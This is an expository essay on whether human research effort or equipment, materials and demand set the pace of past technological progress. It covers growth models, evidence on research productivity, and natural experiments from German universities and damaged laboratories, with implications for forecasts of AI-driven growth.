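# Whether human thinking or capital, materials and demand limited past technological progress

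## What it means for an input to limit technological progress

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with the resources they have. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. By this measure, an economy that gets more out of the same workers and machines has better technology. Progress requires several inputs. Researchers have to think of new methods and test them, which takes laboratories, instruments and materials. Firms then have to turn the results into goods, and customers have to want those goods at the price charged. Historians and economists have long argued about which of these inputs held progress back.

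The question now matters in practice because AI systems can do a growing part of a researcher's thinking. Abundant machine thinking should speed up nearly everything if thinking set the pace of past progress, but it may change little if something else did. Forecasts differ accordingly. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) describes AI researchers and chief executives who expect a large effect on economic growth within decades or even years. Coey contrasts them with economists, citing projections by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes most of the gap to how seriously economists take bottlenecks in production.

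MacAskill and Moorhouse, who research the long-term effects of AI, write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the speed of progress has been "driven and limited by the supply of skilled human researchers". Other things equal, more researchers produce more research, so AI that does their cognitive work in effect adds researchers. With enough such AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to fit into a decade. They grant that experiments take time, that somebody has to do the physical work, and that extra thinking becomes less useful if laboratory equipment does not grow along with it. But they doubt these limits would keep progress below a century's worth in a decade, partly because mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if other fields did not, and partly because the extra thinking would go into getting more out of each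 experiment. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly calls intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress" in *The Gentle Singularity*, though energy is a physical input.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates by contrast in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research and development (R&D) produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from capital deepening (more equipment and buildings per worker), and much of the rest from better management, the spread of known methods and learning by doing (the improvement that comes from making and using a thing). The essay also points out that software libraries and labour-saving instruments have already automated much research work without any explosion in progress. The computer scientists Arvind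 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a compatible view in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, arguing that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, where better technical design cannot remove them.

### Invention, development and diffusion

A technology goes through three stages before it has much effect. First, someone invents it, meaning they show that it can work. Developers then turn the invention into a product that works reliably at a tolerable cost. Finally, the product spreads among its possible users, which economists call diffusion. The input in short supply can differ from one stage to the next, so a technology may have no single limiting input.

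Synthetic rubber is a good example. Kline and Rosenberg report in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) that scientists had largely completed the basic research before the First World War. But natural rubber stayed cheap between the wars, and synthetic rubber had poor commercial prospects until the Second World War cut the supply of natural rubber and drove up its price. Wartime investment then paid for development, costs fell as producers gained experience, and synthetic rubber kept a peacetime market in many uses. More chemists in 1925 would have done little for synthetic rubber unless they had found a way to make it far more cheaply, which would have had the same effect as a large enough rise in the price of natural rubber.

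In electric power, the holdup came during development. Generating a kilowatt-hour took 7 pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, and Kline and Rosenberg find no sudden major change of product or process behind the gain. Engineers improved boilers and turbines, and gradually raised temperatures and pressures as new alloy steels allowed. The available metals limited how well a power station could perform, but metallurgists worked to improve them, so a shortage of materials in one industry was partly a research problem in another. This makes it harder to treat thinking and materials as separate limits.

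Shipping containers were a simple idea, and the changes they required to ships and dockside equipment were easy to understand. The main obstacle to their adoption, according to Kline and Rosenberg, was resistance from the unions. Better engineers could not have done much to overcome that resistance.

They also warn against assuming that the stages run only from science to market. Users' complaints lead designers to revise their work, and design problems lead scientists to do more research. Edison, who often expressed contempt for mathematicians, had to hire one to analyse the parallel circuit in his lighting system. Technology can also advance without the science, as when people invented the bicycle and improved it for a century without an accepted analysis of its stability. That work still required thinking, so "thinking" includes design and tinkering as well as science, and a count of scientists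 or of R&D spending misses part of it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides by Narayanan, divides the path more finely for AI. Developers first produce a model with certain capabilities and then an application that people can rely on. Individuals then learn to use the application, and organisations, laws and norms adapt afterwards. Each step has its own speed limit. Machine thinking could plausibly shorten the early steps a good deal, but people would still learn at human speed.

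### Three meanings of "limited"

Even within one stage, people mean different things when they say an input "limited" progress. They may mean that there would have been no progress without it, that its growth accounts for the progress that took place, or that an extra unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged, would have helped more than an extra unit of anything else. Economists and their critics sometimes switch between these meanings.

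The limiting input to technological progress is the one whose increase, with the others held fixed, would speed progress most. In an imaginary chemistry laboratory, every experiment needs electricity, a week of one chemist's work and one slot on an instrument. The laboratory begins a decade with ten chemists and twenty slots a week, and finishes ten experiments a week. Ten years later it has twenty-five chemists but still only twenty slots, and finishes twenty experiments a week. All three inputs were indispensable throughout, and the chemists account for all of the growth because no other input grew. But the slots are now the limiting input, because one more slot a week would add an experiment every week, while another chemist or more electricity would add nothing.

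Epoch AI's figure of a fifth is an estimate of how much of observed labour productivity growth came from R&D. It uses official American estimates for 1988 to 2022, in which privately financed R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Epoch AI doubles this to 0.4 to allow for public research, and compares it with labour productivity growth of about 1.9 percent a year. The estimate may well be right, but it doesn't measure what extra research would have achieved. Epoch AI itself accepts that a technology able to automate all R&D, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. The half of growth attributed to capital deepening is also hard to separate from R&D. A firm that buys its first computers adds to capital per worker, but it could not have bought them before engineers had designed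 them.

Anyone who proposes to add machine thinking needs to know the value of an extra unit of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called this the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and which other factors become limiting once intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to measure it. In his model, a research team divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include everything from microscopes to AI. If the machines become 1 percent more productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by 1 percent multiplied by the machines' share of the budget. Labour takes about two-thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves roughly a third for everything else. The 1 percent improvement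 in machines therefore raises the rate of progress by about a third of a percent, while an equal improvement in the people raises it by about two-thirds of a percent.

Whether this makes researchers the limiting input depends on whether the inputs are compared by the dollar or by the percentage point. A team that spends its budget well gets as much progress from its last dollar on people as from its last dollar on machines, since otherwise it would move the money, so by the dollar neither input is scarcer. But a 1% increase in the larger budget item adds more progress than a 1% increase in the smaller one. Jones adds that much of the non-labour third consists of buildings and materials, which AI cannot obviously replace. He also expects the answer to vary by field, because thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics, while experiments make up a large share in drug development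 and particle physics.

### Complements, substitutes and the elasticity of substitution

Budget shares are a guide only to the effects of small improvements. The effect of doubling an input, or of increasing it far more than that, depends on how well it can substitute for the others.

Research labour is the thinking and hands-on work of people who do research, and "cognition" is the thinking part of it. Research capital is the equipment, buildings, computers and stocks of materials they use. Two inputs are complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with the chemists and the instrument slots. They are substitutes when one can replace the other. In actual research, labour and capital are partly complements and partly substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the case for each in AI research, where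 the main capital is computing power. Researchers who choose and design their experiments more carefully can need less computing power. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and a test may need a lot of computing power however good the idea is.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), expresses how easily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula in which this number stays constant whatever the amounts of the inputs. With research capital K and research labour L, it gives effective research effort F:

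$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the importance of capital relative to labour. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At exactly 1 the exponents no longer work, so economists use a simpler expression, K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas case.

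The formula takes a kind of average of the two inputs, and the lower σ is, the closer that average is to the smaller input. If the inputs have equal weight (γ = 1/2) and both start at 1, output is 1 for any σ. If the number of researchers then doubles while equipment stays the same, output depends on σ. With perfect substitutes (an infinite σ), the exponents are 1 and output is the ordinary average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. With σ at 0.5, the exponents are −1. The average of 1/1 and 1/2 is 0.75, and output is 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

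| Elasticity of substitution | Output after doubling researchers alone | Gain from a little more equipment, compared with the same addition of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | Equal |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 2 times as large |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.33 | 4 times as large |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | Only equipment helps |

Doubling the equipment as well would bring output to 2 in every row. The difference between the rows showing 1.5 and 1.33 grows with larger increases in researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, even a thousandfold increase in researchers alone would not quite double output.

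The last column shows how the formula identifies the limiting input. Before the doubling, a small addition to either input was worth the same at any elasticity above zero. Afterwards, unless the two are perfect substitutes, equipment is the limiting input because researchers have become more plentiful. Even if a historian correctly concludes that a shortage of researchers held back progress in 1900, that conclusion could therefore be a poor guide to the effects of adding a very large number of machine researchers. The elasticity also determines whether an input is indispensable. At an elasticity of 1 or below, as Jones notes for his own version of the formula, output is zero if one input is entirely absent, however much there is of the rest. Above 1, no input is strictly indispensable.

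The formula makes the simplifying assumption that doubling every input doubles the result. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that this holds for ordinary goods, because a factory can always do the same thing twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work has mostly wasted its effort. F is therefore best read as effort, and a further equation, the idea production function, is needed to get from effort to progress.

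The other simplification is that L lumps all researchers together. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that models of this kind imply, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that complement one another, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. The scarce input may then be one kind of thinking that only people can supply, and its supply would soon limit progress even if AI were superb at the other kinds.

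## The case that research effort set the pace

Economists who think research effort set the pace of progress usually argue from the idea production function, which relates progress to research effort and existing knowledge.

### The idea production function

The equation depends on ideas being what economists call "nonrival", meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Giving a million workers faster computers takes a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. Charles Jones, the Chad Jones whose growth projections Coey cites, concludes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that average income depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the amount per person. More people can therefore mean more inventors without making each invention less valuable to its users.

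Paul Romer wrote the version that later work starts from, in a 1990 article that helped to win him a Nobel Prize. It has A for the stock of ideas, which Romer counts as designs for new goods, and L for research labour. Each researcher produces new designs at the rate δA, where δ (delta) is a constant. The rate rises with A because researchers learn from earlier designs. In Romer's example, an engineer today may have no more years of training than one a century ago, but can draw on a hundred more years of solved problems. Adding up over all researchers gives the number of new designs a year, written Ȧ:

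$$\dot{A}=\delta L A$$

Dividing both sides by A turns this into a growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=\delta L$$

If a thousand researchers keep technology growing at 1 percent a year, two thousand keep it growing at 2 percent a year for ever.

Romer's equation deliberately simplifies how real laboratories work. He thought research relied more on knowledge and trained people than other work did. He then adopted what he called an "extreme specification", in which research used nothing else, largely to keep the algebra manageable. Because he left equipment out by assumption, the equation is no evidence that equipment was unimportant. He also wrote that unlimited growth in his model was "more like an assumption than a result", since it follows from letting each researcher's output rise in exact proportion to A.

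Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that growth in industrial countries had not risen with research effort as Romer's equation implies. Jones (2002) later reported that research scientists and engineers tripled as a share of American workers between 1950 and 1993, to more than three-quarters of 1 percent. The workforce grew as well, so by Romer's equation American growth should have more than tripled. Instead, income per person kept rising at around 2 percent a year, much as it had since the nineteenth century.

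Jones kept Romer's idea but let further progress become harder:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=\frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly percentage improvements get harder to find as knowledge builds up. Romer's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. With β between 0 and 1, earlier ideas still help each researcher add more to the stock of knowledge than a predecessor did, but these additions grow more slowly than the stock itself. With β above 1, each researcher's additions shrink as the stock grows.

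Progress can continue at a constant rate only if the right-hand side stays constant, so the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research labour, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_L$$

where g_A and g_L are the annual growth rates of technology and research labour. If research labour stops growing, steady growth in technology is impossible.

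Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3, and technology is growing at 1 percent a year. To keep up that rate, the number of researchers has to grow by 3 percent a year. Technology then doubles in about 70 years, while the number of researchers grows eightfold. If the number of researchers never changes, technology takes about 233 years to double, and by then it is growing at only an eighth of a percent a year. A sudden doubling of researchers doubles the growth rate at first, but the extra progress uses up the easier ideas. The boost to growth fades, and technology ends up about 26 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

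Better education can make up for a shortage of researchers only temporarily, because years of schooling cannot rise forever. In the long run, Jones's model ties growth to population. The United States has not yet reached that point. Jones calculates that population growth supplied only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950, with the rest coming from rising education, a better allocation of resources and a rising share of people in research. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attribute more than three-quarters of growth over the period to education and research intensity. That share is far larger than the fifth that Epoch AI attributes to R&D, partly because it includes education. These calculations depend on the model's equation being right, so they cannot test it.

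Another possible explanation for why more researchers did not bring faster growth is that they spread out over more products. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, describes a family of models in which a larger population makes a wider variety of products, so each product gets as much research attention as before and growth stays level without ideas getting harder to find. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If the number of products grows more slowly, growth speeds up with population again, and if it grows faster, long-run growth once more depends on population growth.

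### A million years of population growth

Good counts of researchers do not go back very far. For earlier periods, Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) used the whole population instead. Kremer assumed that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, so technology grows at the rate δP, where P is population. This is Romer's equation with everyone counted as a possible inventor.

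Kremer then added an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology fed more people and did not make them richer. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × P^α, where α (alpha) is below 1 because extra workers on the same land produce less and less. Income per person is then A/P^(1−α). For income to stay at subsistence, P^(1−α) has to grow exactly as fast as A, and so

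$$\frac{\dot{P}}{P}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=\frac{\delta P}{1-\alpha}$$

The percentage growth rate of population should therefore be proportional to population. If the pace of technological progress had not depended on the number of people, there would be no such relationship.

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (percent a year) | Growth rate per billion people |
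|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant. It varies by a factor of about three, while population rises more than 700-fold. Some of the periods in between fit badly, especially those of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, but across all 37 periods in Kremer's data, each extra billion people is associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The pattern could not last, because it implies that population eventually becomes infinite. In 1960 a team of electrical engineers extrapolated it and announced, presumably as a joke, that this would happen on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth rates had begun to fall by the 1970s, which Kremer attributes to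 richer people having fewer children.

The population figures before 200 BC are estimates from archaeology and anthropology. Kremer points out that random errors in them would bias the data against his result, because underestimating the population in one period makes it look both smaller and faster-growing than it was.

The acceleration of technology is hard to explain by supposing that each invention made the next one easier and population merely followed. Kremer calculates that, without any contribution from population size, this effect could produce the historical pattern only if the yearly addition to technology rose with roughly the fourth power of its level. A doubling of technology, such as took place after the Second World War, would then have made its growth rate eight times as high, but nothing close to that increase occurred.

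Kremer's other evidence comes from regions that lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If population density was about equal everywhere, the larger regions began with more people and should have been more technologically advanced when Europeans restored contact around 1500. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after they were cut off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with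 Flinders Island.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The last column gives the densities the model predicts if every region started at the same density in 10,000 BC, with inventiveness per person set to match the Old World's actual density. The predictions are close for Australia and Tasmania, but the prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density, and the table's 14 million people there is already a low estimate. The model also requires people to be about six times as inventive as the world population figures suggest. Kremer called his assumptions here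 "heroic".

Five regions is a small sample, and land area is correlated with much besides population. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, for example. But unlike the world totals, the comparison covers societies that could not copy one another. Among countries in contact, a country's own population matters much less. In Kremer's example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but is richer because it can use the whole world's inventions.

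A larger population also has more buyers. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it, so an inventor with ten million possible customers can afford work that one with ten thousand cannot. Kremer notes that in two of the theories he builds on, research output rises more than in proportion to population because the market grows too. He also cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that people in large populations invent more per head because they can specialise and learn from one another. The numbers of buyers and specialists grow along with the number of inventors, so their effects cannot be separated using population size alone.

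Tasmania suggests another mechanism. Its people once made bone tools, then lost the ability. A small population can lose a skill when the few people who have it die. In that case, the population lacks a way to keep knowledge, which is different from the thinking that produces it.

Kremer's evidence makes it likely that population size mattered a great deal for most of history, but it does not establish that people mattered mainly as thinkers. Population size may also have become less important over time. Kremer raises this possibility in a footnote, suggesting that growth may have stayed level after the war because the main constraint had shifted from invention to things that only one user can have at a time.

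### Research effort since the 1930s

For the twentieth century, economists can look at research directly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates research productivity by dividing the annual percentage growth in a measure of technology by the amount of research effort. Research productivity is the constant δ in Romer's equation, so if it falls, ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that β is above zero.

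For the American economy as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity. Research effort rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth stayed level or fell. Progress per unit of effort therefore fell to less than a twentieth of its earlier level. Assuming no duplication (λ = 1), Jones finds that these figures fit a β of about 3, the value in the worked example above.

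Kremer had fitted Jones's equation to both population history and modern growth, and got a much lower β of 0.6, with a λ of 1.2. With those values, a permanent doubling of researchers eventually makes technology four times as advanced, compared with 26 percent more advanced when β is 3. Much of the gap comes from Kremer's assumption that modern research effort grew in line with population, at about 1 percent a year, when it actually grew several times faster. Using the equation to forecast the effect of a large increase in researchers requires first settling the value of β.

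Critics have disputed the phrase "harder to find". Matt Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of American corn. Agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels to 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Bloom and his co-authors would call this a decline in research productivity. Their critics reply that the same effort produced the same yearly gain in bushels, so nothing had become harder. Bloom's team chose percentages because, in growth theory, incomes can grow by a constant percentage only if technology does too. Either description is adequate for the question of what set the pace of progress, since both sides agree that constant effort did not sustain a constant percentage growth rate.

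Another criticism is that progress consists mainly of new kinds of technology, which a study of one technology can miss. A study of horse breeding, for example, would have missed the invention of the car. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at broader measures, such as the years of life saved by medicine as treatments changed, and the sales and market value of companies, which do not depend on any particular technology. Raising these also took more and more research. Clancy reports that other researchers have found the same for companies in China and Germany, and for total factor productivity in a wider set of countries between 1996 and 2015, though with some exceptions.

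Rising research effort alongside steady growth could also mean that the extra effort achieved nothing. Research budgets tend to grow as economies grow, and technology might have improved just as fast without most of the increase. The American totals cannot rule this out, because we can't observe what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1930s level. Corn comes a little closer to a test, because research on it did level off, and percentage growth in yields slowed, as Jones's equation implies. This is only one crop over 28 years, but it is some reason to think that the growth in effort elsewhere had an effect.

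### Computer chips

If better technology could free researchers from needing ever more effort, it should have done so in computer chips. Engineers use computers to design and test new chips, so each generation of chips gave them better tools for making the next.

The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of about 35 percent a year known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues find that by the end of their period each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research effort thus grew roughly 6 or 7 percent a year, and dividing this by the 35 percent growth in transistors gives a β of about 0.2. To keep up the pace, each doubling of transistors required about 15 percent more research effort than the one before. Each doubling of total factor productivity, with a β of 3, requires eight times as much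 as the one before.

The low β for chips is what one would expect if the tools helped a great deal. After twenty doublings, a chip holds about a million times as many transistors. A unit of research effort thus added some fifty thousand times as many transistors to a chip each year in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But keeping the doublings going required adding about a million times as many each year, so the tools did not keep up, even though they had improved enormously.

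For testing the theory that researchers had spread out over more products, chips are also better than the whole economy, because transistor density is a single line of improvement. But the blog Nintil objects that the figures combine very different companies, including some that had little to do with Moore's law, and that Intel's spending dominates the total. Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's grew only 2.4-fold, so Intel may simply have been getting worse at research.

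Nintil then repeated the calculation with only TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, and the makers of chip-making equipment. This leaves out nearly all spending on design, which might have gone into saving power rather than fitting in more transistors. Effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether Nintil adjusted spending for wages or for consumer prices. Research productivity therefore fell with either set of companies, though by different amounts. Nintil admits having no good explanation for why the problems should get harder faster than the tools get better.

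Computers took over a large amount of engineers' calculating and checking in these decades, which makes chips an early case of partly automated thinking. Progress in chips did not accelerate as a result, but it might well have slowed without the computers, and people still had to decide what to try. Chips are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if machines did all the thinking.

### Spending counted as researchers

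Bloom and his co-authors calculated their 18-fold rise in the "effective number of researchers" by dividing R&D spending by the wage of skilled workers, rather than counting engineers. This is the number of people a company could hire if it spent its whole research budget on salaries, but actual budgets also pay for instruments, buildings and materials.

Clancy illustrates this with an imaginary industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, it employs 500 actual scientists in both years. If the industry instead spends $160 million in 2000, with all of the extra $80 million going on laboratory equipment, it still employs 500 scientists, but its effective researchers double to 2,000. If technology has not progressed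 any faster, research productivity has halved.

Measuring research effort by spending includes equipment, which is a real cost of research that a headcount would leave out. It also gives more weight to better researchers, as long as their pay reflects how good they are. The measure is misleading only if someone takes "researchers" literally, which is easy to do because the paper's abstract describes an 18-fold rise in the "number of researchers".

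For the American economy as a whole, counting effective researchers gives a fairly similar result to counting people. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, calculate that effective researchers grew by 2.45 percent a year between 1968 and 2019, and actual research labour by 2.1 percent. Over the whole period, effective researchers increased about 3.5-fold and research labour just under threefold. Productivity growth did not triple, so the main finding still holds if we count people instead. The difference between the two measures may be much larger in the chip industry, because so much of its research depends on expensive machinery.

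Counting people correctly does not solve the underlying problem, because research capital was growing at the same time. Growiec and colleagues put its growth at 3.4 percent a year, or about 5.5-fold over the period, and estimate that equipment was the scarcer of the two inputs. In Jones's equation, β includes the effect of everything that lowers progress per unit of effort, so it will be high if the remaining ideas are harder to think of, or if they are just as easy to think of but need costlier experiments to test. Clancy mentions other possible causes unrelated to how hard ideas are, such as companies doing less basic science and universities giving more weight to citations.

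The record since the 1930s is thus reasonable evidence that progress depended on total research effort, meaning people together with their equipment, and that keeping a steady pace took more effort every decade. It cannot show how much of that effort had to be thinking. Research might cost more each year in one industry because the problems take more people longer to work out, and in another because each test needs a more expensive machine, even though the problems take no longer to work out. Both industries could have the same research spending, the same rate of progress and the same β. Free and unlimited machine thinking would greatly speed up research in the first industry but help much less in the second.

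## Researchers against laboratory equipment

The effects of people and equipment are hard to separate, because good scientists attract money for instruments and well-equipped departments attract good scientists. Economists have therefore studied disasters in which departments lost scientists but kept their equipment, or the reverse.

### Dismissals and bombing in German universities

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. By 1940 the government had dismissed about 15 percent of physicists, 14 percent of chemists and 19 percent of mathematicians at universities in Germany and Austria. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) compared how these two losses affected scientific output.

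Waldinger (2012), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design. The study covers 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics, with staff lists for seven years between 1926 and 1980. Losses of staff and buildings both varied widely between departments. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians and about a tenth of its chemists, but none of its physicists. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, so chance largely determined which departments' buildings burned. Waldinger measured the damage to each department from reports in university archives, and its output by articles in leading journals. He then checked whether output fell further in departments that had lost more people or more of their buildings.

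| | Dismissals | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a 10 percent loss soon afterwards | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
| Output by 1961 | Still lower | No clear difference |
| Output by 1970 | Still lower | Slightly higher than in undamaged departments |
| Publications lost by affected departments up to 1980 | 33.5 percent | 5.7 percent |

A standard deviation here measures how much output varied across departments in the same subject. The average department had about ten scientists, so a 10 percent loss of staff was about one person.

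Much of the lasting damage came through recruitment. By 1980 the departments that had lost scientists were back to normal size, but their new hires were weaker, especially where the government had dismissed someone outstanding. Losing a scientist from the top 5 percent lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing a scientist of any quality. At Göttingen, the mathematician David Hilbert had helped recruit the physicist Max Born, who then used his influence to hire another physicist, James Franck. The university lost both Born and Franck in 1933. The colleagues who stayed in such departments published as much as before, so the outstanding scientists seem to have mattered mainly for the people they attracted and trained.

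The persistence of the loss is therefore weak evidence about whether human thinking limited progress. A comparison between departments counts the whole difference as damage, even though someone who turned down Göttingen may have gone to Munich instead. Most of the dismissed scientists also found university posts abroad, so science as a whole lost less than their old departments did.

The recovery from bombing is equally ambiguous, because Germany rebuilt. Some universities required each student to do up to 1,000 hours of building work, and most had finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s. Waldinger accepts that the recovery does not mean buildings are irrelevant. The effect of losing an input lasts longer when the input is harder to replace, but even an easily replaced input may be essential to research.

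The immediate effects are a better guide to which input was limiting, but the difference between them is uncertain. Waldinger's first staff list after the bombing dates from 1950, when rebuilding had been under way for years. The damage reports are also imprecise. When he corrected for their errors using separate university-wide figures, the estimated effect of losing 10 percent of a department's buildings rose from 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations for 1950, and was still 0.11 for 1961. The dismissed scientists were also better than average, so losing 10 percent of staff often meant losing a much larger share of a department's ability. The dismissed physicists made up 15 percent of the profession but had received 64 percent of the citations to its recent papers.

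Without the correction, losing 10 percent of the people did about four times as much harm as losing 10 percent of the buildings. With it, the ratio is about 1.6. Benjamin Jones's budget shares, which put two-thirds of R&D spending on labour, would imply a ratio of 2. The German record is thus compatible with people having been the larger input, even if extra money spent on them would have achieved no more than the same money spent on other inputs.

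Waldinger found no difference between subjects in the effect of bombing, even though buildings should matter least in mathematics. The samples for single subjects are small, so he may have missed one. Or much of the harm may have come from losing offices and books, which mathematicians need too. Fires destroyed many professors' private libraries, while some departments had moved their instruments to safer towns. Either way, the German evidence shows little about instruments in particular. Waldinger adds that some fields now depend on very expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, and that the effects of physical losses might last longer there.

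Departments that suffered both losses did slightly worse in 1950 than the two separate effects would predict, as one would expect if people and buildings are complements. But the difference disappeared when Waldinger weighted papers by citations.

### Fires and floods since 1980

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied more recent losses at individual laboratories. They collected 102 fires, floods, technical failures, acts of vandalism and similar events between 1980 and 2012 in North America, Western Europe and Australia. They excluded events that killed or injured scientists or that scientists had apparently caused through carelessness. They followed the heads of 244 damaged laboratories for up to 20 years before and after the event, and paired each with an unaffected scientist elsewhere who had a similar career and publication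 record.

After the damage, the laboratory heads published 16 percent fewer papers than their counterparts, or about 0.6 fewer a year. The gap had not closed 15 years later. Their output of papers in the top 5 percent by citations fell by about 28 percent, while their output of papers in the bottom half fell by about 14 percent.

Several comparisons suggest that the loss of equipment caused the decline. Laboratories in the same department that escaped damage showed no decline, and those with less than $100,000 of damage showed no clear decline. In most sciences, a paper's last author heads the laboratory and its first author did most of the work. The laboratory heads published fewer papers as last author but no fewer as first author. If shock or discouragement had been the main problem, their first-author papers should have declined too.

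The harm depended on which kind of equipment the laboratory lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment "generic" if a laboratory can buy it, and "specialised" if scientists have made, bred or collected it themselves for a particular line of research. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 did about $4 million of damage, but one of the scientists thought the worst loss was the genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

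| What the laboratory lost | Change in output, with papers weighted by the journal's standing |
|---|---|
| Generic equipment only | −6 percent (could be chance) |
| At least some specialised equipment | −24 percent |
| At least some specialised equipment, newer laboratory | −33 percent |
| At least some specialised equipment, older laboratory | −16 percent |

Heads of older laboratories were more likely to change topic after losing specialised equipment, and their output partly recovered. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that the old collections had kept them working on subjects that were running out of good questions.

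Generic equipment was still important. In the first two years, laboratories that had lost only generic equipment did even worse than the others. They recovered once insurers, universities or relief funds had paid for replacements. Among the oldest third of laboratories, those that had lost only generic equipment ended up about 60 percent more productive than their counterparts, apparently because they now had modern machines. This estimate can rest on a few dozen laboratories at most, so its exact size is unreliable. But of these results, it comes closest to a direct test of whether equipment limited research, because the same researchers got better equipment and their work sped up.

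The evidence comparing kinds of equipment is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Most laboratories that lost specialised equipment also lost generic equipment, and they tended to have more damage overall. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found similar patterns after accounting for the extent of the damage, but do not claim to have isolated the effect of specialisation.

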